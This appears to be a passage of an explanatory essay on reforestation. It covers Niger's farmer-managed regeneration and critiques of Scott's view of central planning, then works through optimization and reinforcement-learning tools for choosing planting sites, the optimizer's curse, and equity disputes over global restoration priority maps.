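Many fields in southern Niger look bare but contain living stumps and roots of trees cut long ago. The stumps keep sending up shoots. In farmer-managed natural regeneration, a farmer chooses which shoots to cut and protects the rest while growing crops around them. The method needs no nursery, and a shoot on an old root system is much more likely to survive a dry year than a new seedling.

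USGS's *Landscape Restoration and Re-greening* puts the improved land at about 5 million hectares, which now produces more than 500,000 additional tonnes of food a year. The main study, Reij, Tappan and Smale's *Agroenvironmental Transformation in the Sahel* (2009), drew on aerial photographs, satellite images and fieldwork. Accounts of the change often cite 200 million new trees, which would be about 40 per hectare. The Great Green Wall plots in Senegal had 5.7 more trees per hectare than the land around them.

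Ownership seems to have mattered a great deal. The state had long claimed the trees, so a farmer who let one grow could not count on being allowed to cut it. Stickler (2012), in *Niger*, describes farmers nurturing roots and stumps on once-barren land after they gained rights to benefit from the trees.

There are two reasons to be careful with this success. First, the extra food works out at 100 kilograms per hectare, a figure so round that it suggests somebody multiplied the area by an assumed gain instead of measuring harvests. Second, some of those who report the success also promote the method. Tropenbos International (2023), for example, calls it "possibly the largest positive environmental transformation in Africa" and wants it to be the backbone of the Great Green Wall.

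The causes of the regrowth are also uncertain. It followed the severe droughts of the 1970s and 1980s, so better rain must have helped. Comparing farms with equal rainfall but different rules on tree ownership would help separate the effect of the rules from that of rain.

Outsiders also brought useful knowledge, but each farmer decided whether and how to use it. *Regreening the Sahel* credits outside actors with pioneering the method. Reij, Smale and Tappan (2009) write in *Re-greening the Sahel* that innovative farmers and nongovernmental organizations improved old local practices, and that a coalition of local, national and international bodies then helped spread them.

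Farmer-managed natural regeneration doesn't work everywhere. *Drivers of farmer-managed natural regeneration in the Sahel. Lessons for restoration* examines 316 plots in Ghana and Burkina Faso. Grazing, intensive farming and a shortage of nearby trees to supply seed held back regrowth, but degraded soil did not. Where the wanted species have disappeared, people still have to plant them.

### Objections to Scott

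None of this fits a simple reading of Scott, in which central plans fail and local knowledge works. Several critics think Scott encourages this reading by choosing the wrong examples. The economist DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott opens his book with German forests rather than the English farms of about a century earlier, where systematic experiments showed which crop rotations and fertilizers gave the best lasting yields. A collection of failures can show how plans go wrong, but Scott would also have to count the plans that worked to show how often plans fail.

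Another economist, Paul Seabright, made a similar point in a 1999 review, arguing that people, including Scott's readers, enjoy stories in which textbook knowledge fails. His example was a wealthy couple with no experience of making wine who bought land in the Languedoc, in southern France, in the early 1970s. They followed the advice of two professors, one an expert on wine and the other on the geology of vineyards, and within a few years critics were comparing their wine with the best of Bordeaux. Seabright found that nobody who heard the beginning of this story expected it to end well.

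Later critics have also cited the Green Revolution, in which scientists bred high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice that fed hundreds of millions of people. It was generic and science-driven, like the schemes Scott attacks. But farmers could usually decide whether to grow the new seed, so it is a better example of successful science than of central planning.

Local practice can also fail. A family that grows a clever mixture of crops may survive losing one but go hungry if it loses two. Farmers ploughed up the Great Plains before the Dust Bowl. In Shandong, farmers replaced mixed riverside trees with poplar because factories would buy it.

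The Shandong case also bears on a dispute between Scott and DeLong. Scott argues that the lessons of failed state plans apply equally to standardization by markets. DeLong calls this "at best undemonstrated" and says Scott avoids acknowledging his debt to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued decades earlier that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among individuals. DeLong is right about the debt, but Shandong's riverbanks are at least one example that supports Scott's claim about markets.

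Scott has a good reply to the charge that he chose his cases selectively. In the book's subtitle, he limits his claim to *certain* schemes, and his four conditions for catastrophe include an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. American foresters had to bargain with landowners who could refuse, so their success is consistent with his theory. Scott also doesn't want to preserve every traditional skill. DeLong quotes him accepting that nobody needs to make fire with flint once matches are cheap.

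A more ambitious reply would use Scott's claim that formal schemes always depend on informal know-how. On this view, the shelterbelts survived because farmers knew how to look after them. That may be true, but no case could count against Scott if we treat every success as proof of local knowledge and every failure as proof that it was missing.

Scott's theory is easier to test if it predicts that trees do better where residents can change or refuse the plan. Kangra, the Himalayan district that Coleman and colleagues studied, is a useful test of that prediction because planting failed there despite elected village governments and joint management of the forests. Scott could answer that villagers had little say over which trees the department planted. If so, voting and rights to use the forest aren't enough, and residents also need influence over the planting itself.

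### Comparing the causes

The table compares six cases with the main explanations for failure. The entries are rough judgments, and another reader might change several of them.

| | Great Plains | Stalin Plan | Three-North | Senegal | Kangra | Niger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Unsuitable sites | Few | Many | Many | Some | Many | Few |
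| Drought | Easing | In places | Yes | Yes | Unlikely cause | Easing |
| Bad science | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Lack of money or labour for care | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Insecure rights to land or trees | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Less than before |
| Coercion | No | Yes | Unclear | Little | No | No |
| Result | 73% of trees survived | About half died within a few years | About 40% of planted area established | One of 36 plots greened more than rain explains | No gain in canopy | More trees on about 5 million hectares |

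Central direction did not guarantee failure, because the Great Plains project had it and succeeded. It is harder to say whether central direction makes failure more likely. Only Niger did largely without it, and farmers there also used a different method. They raised shoots from old roots, while the other projects mostly planted seedlings, so some of Niger's success must come from the method.

Planting failed in Kangra without coercion, a serious shortage of money or insecure rights to the forest, and Coleman and colleagues' comparison with neighbouring land makes drought an unlikely cause. None of these problems is therefore necessary for failure, though they can still be decisive elsewhere, as the broken fences in Senegal show. The Stalin Plan is the most famous failure but the least informative, because it had every problem in the table and nobody can tell whether terror, Lysenko's nests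 or the dry soil of the semi-desert killed the most trees.

Site choice comes closest to separating the good results from the bad. The Great Plains foresters avoided the driest land, and Niger's farmers worked where there were already living roots. The other four projects put many trees where they could not live or where there was no room for more. But the causes still overlap, since in Zhangbei drought and poor soil may together have killed the poplars.

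Central planning can also cause poor siting, so the two are not really competing explanations. An official with a quota of hectares has to find land, and the land nobody defends is often land where trees won't grow. Comparing central and local projects only on equally good sites would therefore leave out one of the main ways central planning does harm. Planners can avoid choosing poor sites, as they did on the Great Plains, where they had a survey of past failures and a rainfall limit on where to plant, and could not use a farmer's land without an agreement.

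The table can be explained equally well by whether the people looking after the trees had a personal stake in them. On the Great Plains and in Niger, these people owned the land or could use the trees, so they lost something when a tree died. In most of the other cases, they had no such stake. Kangra's villagers could use the forest, but the department's pines gave them less reason to care for it. Both successes had good sites and caretakers with a personal stake, so these cases cannot show which mattered more.

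Adding a few more famous projects would not solve the problem. Seven causes that can each be present or absent make 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the table covers at most six. Projects also tend to become famous because they were disasters or triumphs, the same selection problem that DeLong found in Scott's work.

An experiment within a single program could give much better evidence. A forestry department would list suitable plots and give each the same budget. For each plot, it would then choose at random whether officials or villagers decide what to plant and, separately, whether the villagers own the trees. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of each change and whether the two work better together. The department would have to wait years to judge the results, because a stand can look healthy for years before it fails.

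## How do optimization programs choose what to plant, and would they choose monocultures?

An official with a planting quota has to choose land and a tree to plant there. An optimization program can calculate the same choice for millions of sites at once. Whether it assigns a single species to a whole region depends on its objective function and its constraints, which are limits on things such as area, budget or water.

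### The planning problem

Suppose a forestry agency has many sites and a nursery with many species. The decision variables are the numbers that the program may set. Here they are xᵢₛ, the share of site i that planters will cover with species s. In its simplest form the problem is to maximize

Σ aᵢ vᵢₛ xᵢₛ

subject to

Σₛ xᵢₛ ≤ 1 for every site i

Σ aᵢ uᵢₛ xᵢₛ ≤ W

xᵢₛ ≥ 0

where aᵢ is the area of the site, vᵢₛ the carbon that a hectare of the species would store there, uᵢₛ the water it would use, and W the water available to the whole region. The first limit keeps planters from using the same hectare twice. A budget limit looks like the water limit, with costs in place of water.

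This is a linear program, because its formulas only multiply each variable by a constant and add the results. Software can solve very large linear programs exactly, but anything missing from the formulas has no effect on the plan. If v were the number of seedlings planted per hectare, the proxy that Soviet and Indian officials had to report, the best plan would be the densest planting, whether or not the trees lived.

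### Two species and a water limit

Suppose planters must cover an entire site with species A, species B or a mix of the two. Species A stores 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare and uses 500 millimetres of water a year. Species B stores 3 tonnes and uses 350 millimetres. If area is the only limit, planting only A stores the most carbon.

Now suppose that average water use may not exceed 400 millimetres. If a is the share planted with A, then

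500a + 350(1 − a) ≤ 400

so a can be at most one third. The best plan is one third A and two thirds B, which stores 3.67 tonnes per hectare. Other water limits give other plans:

| Water limit (mm a year) | Species A | Species B | Carbon (t per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |
| 400 | 33% | 67% | 3.67 |
| 370 | 13% | 87% | 3.27 |
| 350 | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

The program mixes the species only because neither one alone makes full use of the water. It chooses a monoculture at both ends of the table. The calculation does not account for the beetles and droughts that killed single-species stands in northern China.

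Even this mixture depends on the rule that planters must cover all the land. If bare ground used no water, they could plant A on 80 percent of the site, leave the rest empty, and store 4 tonnes within the same water limit. The mixture is better only if unplanted land uses more than 125 millimetres of water a year. Grass usually uses more than that in places wet enough for trees, but if a planner forgot to count the grass's water use, the program would plant only A and leave part of the site unplanted.

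Suppose the agency planted the mixture for 400 millimetres but the site could supply only 370. The trees would use 30 millimetres a year more than the supply. If all of that came out of an aquifer with a specific yield of 0.1, the water table would fall by 0.3 metres a year, or 9 metres in 30 years. A plan for 370 millimetres would have avoided this and stored 3.27 tonnes of carbon per hectare, 0.4 tonnes less than the mixture the agency planted.

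An error in the estimated water limit does so much damage because the best plan uses all the water the limit allows. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, half of these plans will use too much water. A forester who planted less than the land seemed able to support, out of caution or lack of money, would have left a margin for error.

### Why the best plan has so few species

If a linear program has a best plan, at least one best plan is at a corner of the set of allowed plans. With two species, this set is a polygon. Carbon rises steadily in one direction across it, so the highest value is at a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie.

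A plan for n species has n shares to set, and it takes n exact conditions to fix a corner. Each condition is either a share of zero or a binding limit, meaning one that the plan uses up completely. A plan at a corner therefore plants no more species than it has binding limits. If a nursery offers 50 species and only area and water are binding, at least 48 species get no land.

The same counting argument applies to a region. Each site has its own area limit, and a few other limits may apply to all the sites together. A plan for 1,000 sites with one regional water limit and one budget can have at most 1,002 shares above zero, counting unplanted land as a share. Every site needs at least one, which means at most two sites can have more than one. So at least 998 sites are either left empty or planted with a single species.

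The region could still be diverse, because the best species for a wet valley may not be the best for a dry slope. But if one species has even a small advantage nearly everywhere, it will get nearly all the land. A separate water limit for each site would allow two species on each. Without such limits, somebody has to write a reason for diversity into the optimization problem.

### How existing tools frame the problem

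Most of the best-known tools choose where to restore vegetation and leave the species to someone else. Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues (2020), in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration*, divided the world's land into cells of about 25 square kilometres and looked for the best places to restore natural vegetation on 2,870 million hectares of cropland and pasture. Their decision variable is the share of a cell to restore to one of five types of ecosystem: forest, grassland, shrubland, wetland or arid land. In outline, their linear program maximizes

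Σ xᵢ (w₁bᵢ + w₂sᵢ) / cᵢ

where b is the benefit to biodiversity, s the carbon stored and c the cost. Decision-makers have to choose the weights w₁ and w₂, because no calculation can say how many tonnes of carbon a species is worth. The constraints are a total area, sometimes a limit for each country, and a cap on each ecosystem type at its estimated original extent in the cell. The cap prevents the program from turning natural grassland into forest, a mistake that planners have often made in dry regions.

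The biodiversity term contains a reason to spread restoration among habitats. The team estimated each species' risk of extinction as

r = 1 − (h/h₀)^0.25

where h is the habitat the species has now and h₀ the habitat it had originally. Raising a species from 10 to 20 percent of its original habitat lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points, while going from 80 to 90 percent lowers it by about 3. A linear program cannot handle this curve directly, so the team restored the land in 20 steps and recalculated the benefits after each.

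The location of the restored land mattered far more than its area. Restoring 5 percent of converted land cut expected extinctions by 7 to 43 percent, depending on which land was restored, so a target in hectares is a poor guide to the result.

CAPTAIN, the second system, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to raise a score called the reward. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues first built it to choose areas for protection (*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, 2022) and later adapted it to restoration (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, 2026).

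In the restoration version, a small neural network receives 16 numbers about each cell of a map, including its disturbance, cost, potential carbon and threatened species. It ranks the cells, and the simulation removes the disturbance from those at the top. Plants then grow, die and spread seed for one time step before the network ranks the cells again. After 30 steps the program adds up the reward. Training makes small random changes to the network, runs eight simulated landscapes in parallel, and shifts the network towards the changes that scored best, 5,000 times over. The reward is

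R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

The biodiversity part measures how much of each species' population lies in restored cells, and it weights a critically endangered species 64 times as heavily as one of least concern.

In one of the 2022 tests, Silvestro and colleagues rewarded the program only for the area it protected, which was a bad proxy for saving species. The program bought the cheapest land and protected 27.6 percent more cells than random choice did. It also lost 13.6 percent more species on average, though results varied so much between simulations that this difference was not statistically significant.

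The third system chooses where to plant forage crops in northern China's drylands. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Develop AI-Driven Remote Sensing Framework to Map Forage Cultivation Potential* (2025), the team used satellite data and models of water and crop growth to produce training examples. Machine learning then estimated irrigation, plant growth and soil carbon across the region, with a reported accuracy above 90 percent. An optimization step picks the best sites by weighing water use, soil carbon and forage on a single scale. *Smart Satellite Tools Boost Forage Farming in Arid Lands* (2025), from AIRCAS, the institute that led the work, says the method could also suit the Sahel.

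Putting water on the same scale as carbon penalizes water use but doesn't limit it. In the two-species example, let each millimetre of water lower a plan's score by p tonnes of carbon. A then scores 5 − 500p and B scores 3 − 350p. If planters must cover all the land, the best plan is all A when p is below 0.0133 and all B when it is above. No penalty makes the mixture of one third and two thirds the only best plan, and setting p slightly too low raises water use from 350 millimetres to 500. A planner who uses a penalty therefore still needs a hard limit. The two announcements stress that water is scarce but don't explain whether the framework has one.

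### Tools that choose trees, and tools in use

Two recent studies of China come closer to choosing which trees to plant. *Enhancing carbon sinks in China using a spatially-optimized forestation strategy* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses more than three million measurements of individual trees to estimate how much carbon new forest would store. Trees near the edge of a planted forest died more often, so the study's plan places new forest where it would fill gaps and create few new edges. By 2060, this plan would store about 986 million tonnes more carbon than planting the same area at random, an increase of 51 percent.

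For each cell, the team picked the three most climatically suitable of 24 species and species groups, and made a separate plan from each choice. Some of the 24 are mixed forests, but others are single species such as Masson pine. Each plan assigns only one of them to a cell, so whether the cell becomes a monoculture depends on what is on the list. Filling gaps also joins stands, which helps against wind and the other stresses of forest edges, but gives longhorned beetles a continuous path if neighbouring stands are all poplar.

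*Mapping the future afforestation distribution of China* (Song, Zhang and Yan, 2024) uses a program that assigns the government's fixed planting target for each province to the grid cells with the best climate for forest. Its rules protect existing forest, cropland, towns and wetlands, but not grassland. As a result, 40 percent of the new forest area is northern grassland converted to broadleaf forest. Like an official with a quota, the program must place the whole target somewhere, and grassland is the main land left. It calculates suitability from temperature and precipitation, so it would not detect a shrinking aquifer.

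| Tool | What it decides | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| PLANGEA (Strassburg and colleagues) | Which ecosystem type to restore, and where | Restoration planning in Brazil and work on UN biodiversity targets by 2020 |
| CAPTAIN (Silvestro and colleagues) | Which cells to protect or restore | Research studies; the developers call the application to real restoration data a proof of concept |
| Forage framework (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Where to grow forage | Announced as research |
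| Edge-reducing plan (Dong and colleagues) | Where to plant, with species groups chosen by climate | Published as research; still needs data on cost and access |
| Climate-based allocation (Song and colleagues) | Where to place a fixed planting target | Published as research, for use in further studies |

In Brazil, planners have added local goals to PLANGEA, such as clean water in the Atlantic Forest and jobs in the dry Caatinga region. Marxan, an older program that looks for the cheapest way to meet conservation targets, is the most widely used tool of this kind, according to the 2022 CAPTAIN study. But Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, finds that governments have made little practical use of such tools. *Maximizing Nature-based Solutions using Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer design in which an AI agent counts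 climate and water benefits along with the connections between habitats.

### The optimizer's curse

All these programs work from estimates, and when they choose the sites with the highest estimates, they tend to choose sites that were overestimated. Imagine ten sites that would each store exactly 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare. A survey estimates each site with a standard error of 1 tonne, and its errors average zero. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the site with the highest estimate will appear to store about 6.5 tonnes per hectare, when it would actually store 5.

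This is the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes the original illustration by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, in which the best of three equal options looks 0.85 standard deviations too good. The error grows with the number of options:

| Equal options compared | Average overestimate of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
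| 1,000 | 3.24 |

A faster program that compares more sites will therefore lead to more disappointment, unless some of the extra sites really are better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one site is much better than the rest, the program will probably choose it despite errors in the estimates.

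The general rule is

E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ]

where V is an estimate and E an average over many repetitions of the survey. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for programs that fit their decisions to data, and relates it to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training data better than it predicts anything new.

Choosing many sites doesn't cancel the error. If thousands of sites are truly equal and a program selects the top 15 percent, those sites will look about 1.55 standard errors too good on average. The same error affects water estimates. A species can look best because somebody underestimated its water use, and a site can look best because somebody overestimated its groundwater. A program that maximizes carbon within a water limit will tend to select such species and sites.

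Better search cannot repair this. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a simple bound, written for choices within organizations but valid for planting too. If every plan's estimated value is within ε of the truth, and the program finds a plan within δ of the highest estimate, then

loss ≤ 2ε + δ

The loss is the gap between the chosen plan and the best one available. Even with a perfect search, it can reach 2ε, because the estimate for the best plan may be too low by ε while the estimate for the chosen plan is too high by ε. If ε is 1 tonne per hectare and δ, the shortfall from imperfect search, is 0.2 tonnes, a perfect search would lower the worst possible loss only from 2.2 tonnes to 2. Exact search is still worth having, but it reduces only δ. Strassburg and colleagues cite a test in which an older approximate method gave a result at least 30 percent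 worse than linear programming.

By their own estimate, the other term could be large, since restoring the best 15 percent of converted land would store 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Tölgyesi, Csikós and colleagues (2025), in *Limited carbon sequestration potential from global ecosystem restoration*, consider the potential of restoration limited and blame a tree-centred view in some studies for the uncertainty. Solving the optimization problem exactly would not settle that dispute if the problem were wrongly specified.

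### What it costs to get a mixture

The simplest remedy is a diversity constraint, such as a rule that no species may cover more than half of a site. In the two-species example without a water limit, this rule lowers the carbon stored from 5 tonnes to 4, a loss of 20 percent. If B stored 4.8 tonnes instead of 3, the loss would be only 2 percent. The loss is small when the second-best species stores nearly as much carbon as the best. The rule has to apply to each site, because a program could satisfy a regional rule by planting half the region with only A and the other half with only B.

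The optimizer's curse also makes programs overestimate the yield lost by planting a mix of species. If ten species are equally good and each estimated yield has a standard error of 1 tonne per hectare, the program will estimate that planting all ten in equal parts yields about 1.5 tonnes per hectare less than planting the apparent winner, even though the true difference is zero.

A second remedy is to include diversity in the objective. In simulations with 500 species, Silvestro and colleagues tested two versions of CAPTAIN, one trained with no weight on biodiversity and the other with a weight of 0.1, against 0.4 for carbon. Extinction risk fell for 30 percent of species under the first version and for more than 70 percent under the second. If carbon credits were the only income, the first version would have broken even, as designed, and the second would have earned about 10 percent less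 than it cost.

CAPTAIN was then applied to about 3,800 tree and shrub species in South America's Atlantic Forest. When carbon and biodiversity had equal weight, its plans stored roughly 18 percent less carbon than plans optimized for carbon alone, and their total cost was about 1 percent lower. They left 3 to 16 species without any restored habitat, compared with 42 to 55 under the carbon-only plans.

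This is encouraging evidence about choosing land, but weaker evidence about planting. In CAPTAIN, existing plants recover and spread once the disturbance has gone. The developers excluded single-species plantations because of their known harm and because restoration projects in Brazil don't use them. The carbon-only version might well have chosen a fast-growing plantation if it had been an option. The developers also tested the tool themselves, and they had to draw some species' properties at random, including how fast each one grows. When they added random errors to the carbon and cost data, the overlap between the areas chosen in repeated runs fell as low as 51 percent.

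A crude rule for spreading restoration around can make it much more expensive and less effective. When Strassburg and colleagues required every 25-square-kilometre cell to restore 15 percent of its converted land, the biodiversity gain fell by 67 percent and the climate gain by 49 percent, while costs rose by 92 percent. When they applied the same rule to whole countries instead, the biodiversity gain fell by 28 percent. Some of this loss is real, since a hectare of rainforest and a hectare of ordinary pasture differ greatly. The rest may come from the optimizer's curse, which most overstates the benefits of the plan with the freest choice. The comparison also leaves out any benefit of spreading restored land across more places.

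Risk terms are a third way to get a mixture. Suppose that A and B each have a 20 percent chance of dying out, independently of each other, and water is plentiful. Planting only A gives 4 tonnes of carbon on average, but nothing one time in five. A program that looks only at the average will still choose it. A cautious planner can maximize

average carbon − λ × variance

where variance measures how widely the outcomes spread and λ is the planner's dislike of risk. The variance contains the squares of the shares, so the problem is no longer linear and its best plan need not be at a corner. With a as the share of A, the best value is

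a = (18 + 10/λ) / 68

as long as λ is at least 0.2. Below that, the program plants only A. With λ at 0.5, it plants 56 percent A and 44 percent B. Average carbon falls by 18 percent, from 4 tonnes to 3.3, and the standard deviation falls by 38 percent. The chance of losing everything drops from 20 percent to 4. To use this method, an agency has to estimate how closely the two species' losses are linked, and it may have little data for that.

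Robust optimization looks for a plan that works across a range of possible errors. If the water limit in the original example could be anything from 370 to 430 millimetres, the robust plan is the one for 370, with 13 percent A. It stores 0.4 tonnes less carbon than the plan for 400. If the true limit turns out to be 430, the agency will have stored 0.8 tonnes less than it could have.

A related method, robust satisficing, starts with a result that would be good enough. The Technion lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) presents it as one answer to the curse. An agency content with 3.2 tonnes per hectare could plant 10 percent A and 90 percent B. This uses 365 millimetres, so the aquifer would be safe even if the estimated limit of 400 were 35 millimetres too high. But this mix is close to a monoculture, and a pest of B could destroy nearly all of it. Guarding against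 an error about water can make a plan more vulnerable to pests, so the program needs to account for both.

The lecture's other answer is Bayesian. It moves each estimate towards what planners would have expected before the survey, and moves uncertain estimates furthest. Suppose that species typically store 3 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 1. Trials put species C at 6 tonnes with a standard error of 2, and species D at 5 tonnes with a standard error of 0.5. The corrected values are

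C: 3 + 0.2 × (6 − 3) = 3.6

D: 3 + 0.8 × (5 − 3) = 4.6

where 0.2 and 0.8 are 1²/(1² + 2²) and 1²/(1² + 0.5²). The program now chooses D. This removes the bias if the starting assumptions are right, but the lecture asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. The correction also doesn't produce mixtures. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same expectation, it lowers the forecast for the winner without changing which species wins. If they differ, it can favour the species that foresters have studied most, which are often the ones they already plant everywhere.

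The right correction depends on what the agency needs. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of experiments that compare several options, distinguishes picking the best option from estimating how good the chosen one is. A forester deciding what to plant mainly needs to pick the best option. A government that sells carbon credits from the forest also needs an accurate estimate, because if the estimate is too high, it will sell credits for carbon that the trees never store.

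### When many counties use the same program

A shared program could make planting more uniform even if every county decided for itself. Suppose that ten counties each choose one of ten equally good species. If each runs its own trials, their errors will differ, and the counties will end up with about 6.5 different species on average:

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

If ten counties all use one national set of estimates, they will all choose the same species. Each county overestimates its choice by about 1.5 standard errors, whether it uses the national estimates or its own. But when the counties share estimates, a beetle that attacks the chosen species can spread through all ten.

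A program could choose a monoculture without anyone wanting one. A national dataset might still be worth having because it is more accurate than ten small trials. The danger is greatest where the estimates are close and the program reports only the top choice. The Salata Institute's *To restore a forest, know when to step back* describes an approach in which people set the goals and AI helps interpret the data, because a forest has hundreds of species and its outcome may stay uncertain for decades. A farmer, by contrast, can optimize for one crop and correct a bad choice the next year.

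An agency could keep the shared data and avoid much of the uniformity by having the program list every species whose estimate is too close to the best to tell apart from it, then assigning different ones to different counties. In the example with ten equal species, this variety would not reduce the carbon stored.

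## Do AI planners take account of what local people know and want?

An optimization program can take account of residents only if somebody writes them into its objective, constraints or data. Strassburg and colleagues, who made the best-known global plan for restoring vegetation, included biodiversity, carbon and cost, but not what people living on the land know about it and want from it. Their maps of priority areas started a dispute with researchers who had seen tree planting fail in India.

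### The priority map of Kerala

Forrest Fleischman, who helped trace the planting budgets of Himachal Pradesh, once lived for a year in Kerala, a state in southwestern India. The new map marked much of Kerala in red, the colour for the highest priority, and Fleischman knew at once that this was wrong, according to Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022). Kerala's 33 million people grow many of their crops among trees, a practice called agroforestry, and their farms already hold a lot of carbon and many species.

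Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people* that policymakers should not use the maps in their current form. The model compared today's farmland with old-growth vegetation, which implies that the farmers would leave and forest would then take centuries to grow back. The critics fear that governments following the maps would displace people with weak land rights and reduce the food supply. They think restoration can often succeed while people still use the land.

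Strassburg and colleagues had written in the original paper that a global model could not include important social and economic issues, which planners should deal with locally and regionally. In their reply to the critics, quoted by Mongabay, they called the maps "a starting point" and said they had not meant them to guide local restoration directly. They also argued that well-planned restoration can create jobs, raise incomes, strengthen communities and increase what people get from nature.

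The reply is reasonable about what a global model can contain, since nobody could put every grazing right on Earth into a linear program, but it is weaker on the order of decisions. If experts set the priorities and officials consult residents afterwards, residents have to argue against a plan that powerful people already support. Fleischman and colleagues point to REDD+, an international scheme that pays countries to keep their forests. It also came with promises to protect residents, but people still lost their land.

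The critics give no case in which these maps led to an eviction. Fleischman, who has studied Indian forest policy for 15 years, reports that each new call for more trees leads to a new government plan, often on land that Indigenous people also claim. This pattern makes the danger of eviction plausible, but it doesn't show how much a map adds to it.

### Why cheap land is often poor people's land

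The program ranked land by its benefits divided by its cost, and much of that cost was the market value of the crops and livestock that farmers would give up. Fleischman and colleagues object that families eat much of what they grow, so commodity prices don't reflect its full value to them. Poor farmers who cannot borrow also get lower yields, which makes their land look cheap. The program also left out the cost of resettling people and changing land rights, which the critics expect to be far higher than the value of the crops.

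Two neighbouring hectares might gain the same carbon and species. One farmer has credit and fertilizer and grows crops worth $1,000 a year. The other has neither and grows crops worth $250. The poorer farmer's hectare gives the same benefit for a quarter of the cost, so it scores four times as high. But if the poorer household lives on $500 a year and the richer one on $5,000, the poorer household would lose half its income and the richer one a fifth.

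Economists can correct for this by weighting each cost by income:

weighted cost = c × (y₀ / y)^η

Here c is the value of the lost crops, y is the household's income, y₀ is a reference income, and η (eta) sets how much more a lost dollar counts for a poorer household. When η is 0, every dollar counts the same, and the program picks the poorer farmer's land. When η is 1 and the reference income is $5,000, the poorer farmer's loss counts as $2,500 and the richer farmer's as $1,000, so the program picks the richer farmer's land. The choice switches at an η of about 0.6. A household survey can supply the incomes, but someone has to choose η by judging what is fair.

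The map's priority areas do seem to be disproportionately in poor places. Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, calculated how much of each country's farmland is in the top 15 percent of priorities. The share was higher in countries that are poorer, more populated, more unequal and less food-secure, and where more people work in agriculture. Within the tropics, squares of land 5 kilometres across were more likely to be priorities if they were less developed or more populated.

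Several of the original critics also wrote this study, so it is not an independent check. It cannot show that the cost term is responsible, because tropical countries tend to be poor and also have the most species and carbon to gain. Comparing places within the tropics helps, but species are unevenly spread there too. Running the optimization again with the same cost everywhere would show whether the cost term is responsible.

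*Combining socioeconomic and biophysical data to identify people-centric restoration opportunities* ranked 579 Indian districts by poverty and by how suitable their land is for restoration, without considering cost. 116 districts were in the upper half of both rankings. If poverty and suitability were unrelated, there should be about 145, a quarter of the total. Poor districts were therefore, if anything, slightly less suitable, which fits the view that the global plan selects poor people's land because of its cost. This is weak evidence, though, because the study covers only one country and uses a different method from the global plan.

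### How many people live in the priority areas?

The critics' paper takes its figure of 295 million people from an earlier map of land suitable for new forest. The underlying study covered the tropics and also found about a billion people living within 5 miles (8 kilometres) of such land, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Global forest restoration and the importance of empowering local communities*. Löfqvist, Kleinschroth and colleagues give the largest estimate in *How Social Considerations Improve the Equity and Effectiveness of Ecosystem Restoration*. They overlaid existing priority maps on maps of population and human development and found about 1.4 billion people in high-priority areas, disproportionately from groups with low incomes, poor health or little schooling.

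None of these figures is a forecast of how many people would have to move. Fleischman and colleagues warn that turning farms over to restoration may displace hundreds of millions of people, but their warning assumes that farming would stop. In Niger, farmers regrew trees on about 5 million hectares and kept farming around them.

The global plan was much more drastic than that. Doelman and Stehfest (2022) point out in *The risks of overstating the climate benefits of ecosystem restoration* that its most prominent version would return about half of the farmland in Southeast Asia, Central Africa, the Caribbean and Mesoamerica to nature. They would have given more prominence to a version that restores no more than 15 percent of any country's farmland and stores 29 percent less carbon. Strassburg and colleagues answered that 30 of their 52 scenarios, and 40 percent of their results section, dealt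 with practical limits of this kind. That is a fair defence of the research, but the abstract and the main maps presented the plan without those limits, and a busy official is unlikely to read further.

*Optimizing restoration*, another study of India, found that plans with several objectives deliver most of the available benefits with few trade-offs, and that the benefits reach a large proportion of disadvantaged Indians. It treats the number of poor people in restoration areas as a sign that the plans are equitable, while other researchers see a risk of dispossession. Both could be right, since people who live beside a new forest may gain cleaner water but lose their grazing, and a map of where they live cannot show which effect is larger.

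Projects seem more likely to succeed when residents help shape them. Löfqvist and colleagues conclude from existing case studies that projects do better, for people and for ecosystems, when they match local preferences and include residents in running them. As is common with case studies, the link may not be causal, because a well-organized village may be better both at getting a say and at keeping trees alive.

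### Carbon in farmers' trees

The model assumed that every hectare of converted land held 6 tonnes of carbon above ground, whether it was bare pasture or a garden full of fruit trees. Like the German foresters' standard tree, this figure replaces many different things with one number. Doelman and Stehfest cite much higher averages for farmland in some of the priority areas, such as 97 tonnes per hectare in Indonesia, 49 in Cuba and 46 in Ivory Coast. If farms already hold that much, replacing them with forest would add less carbon than the model estimated.

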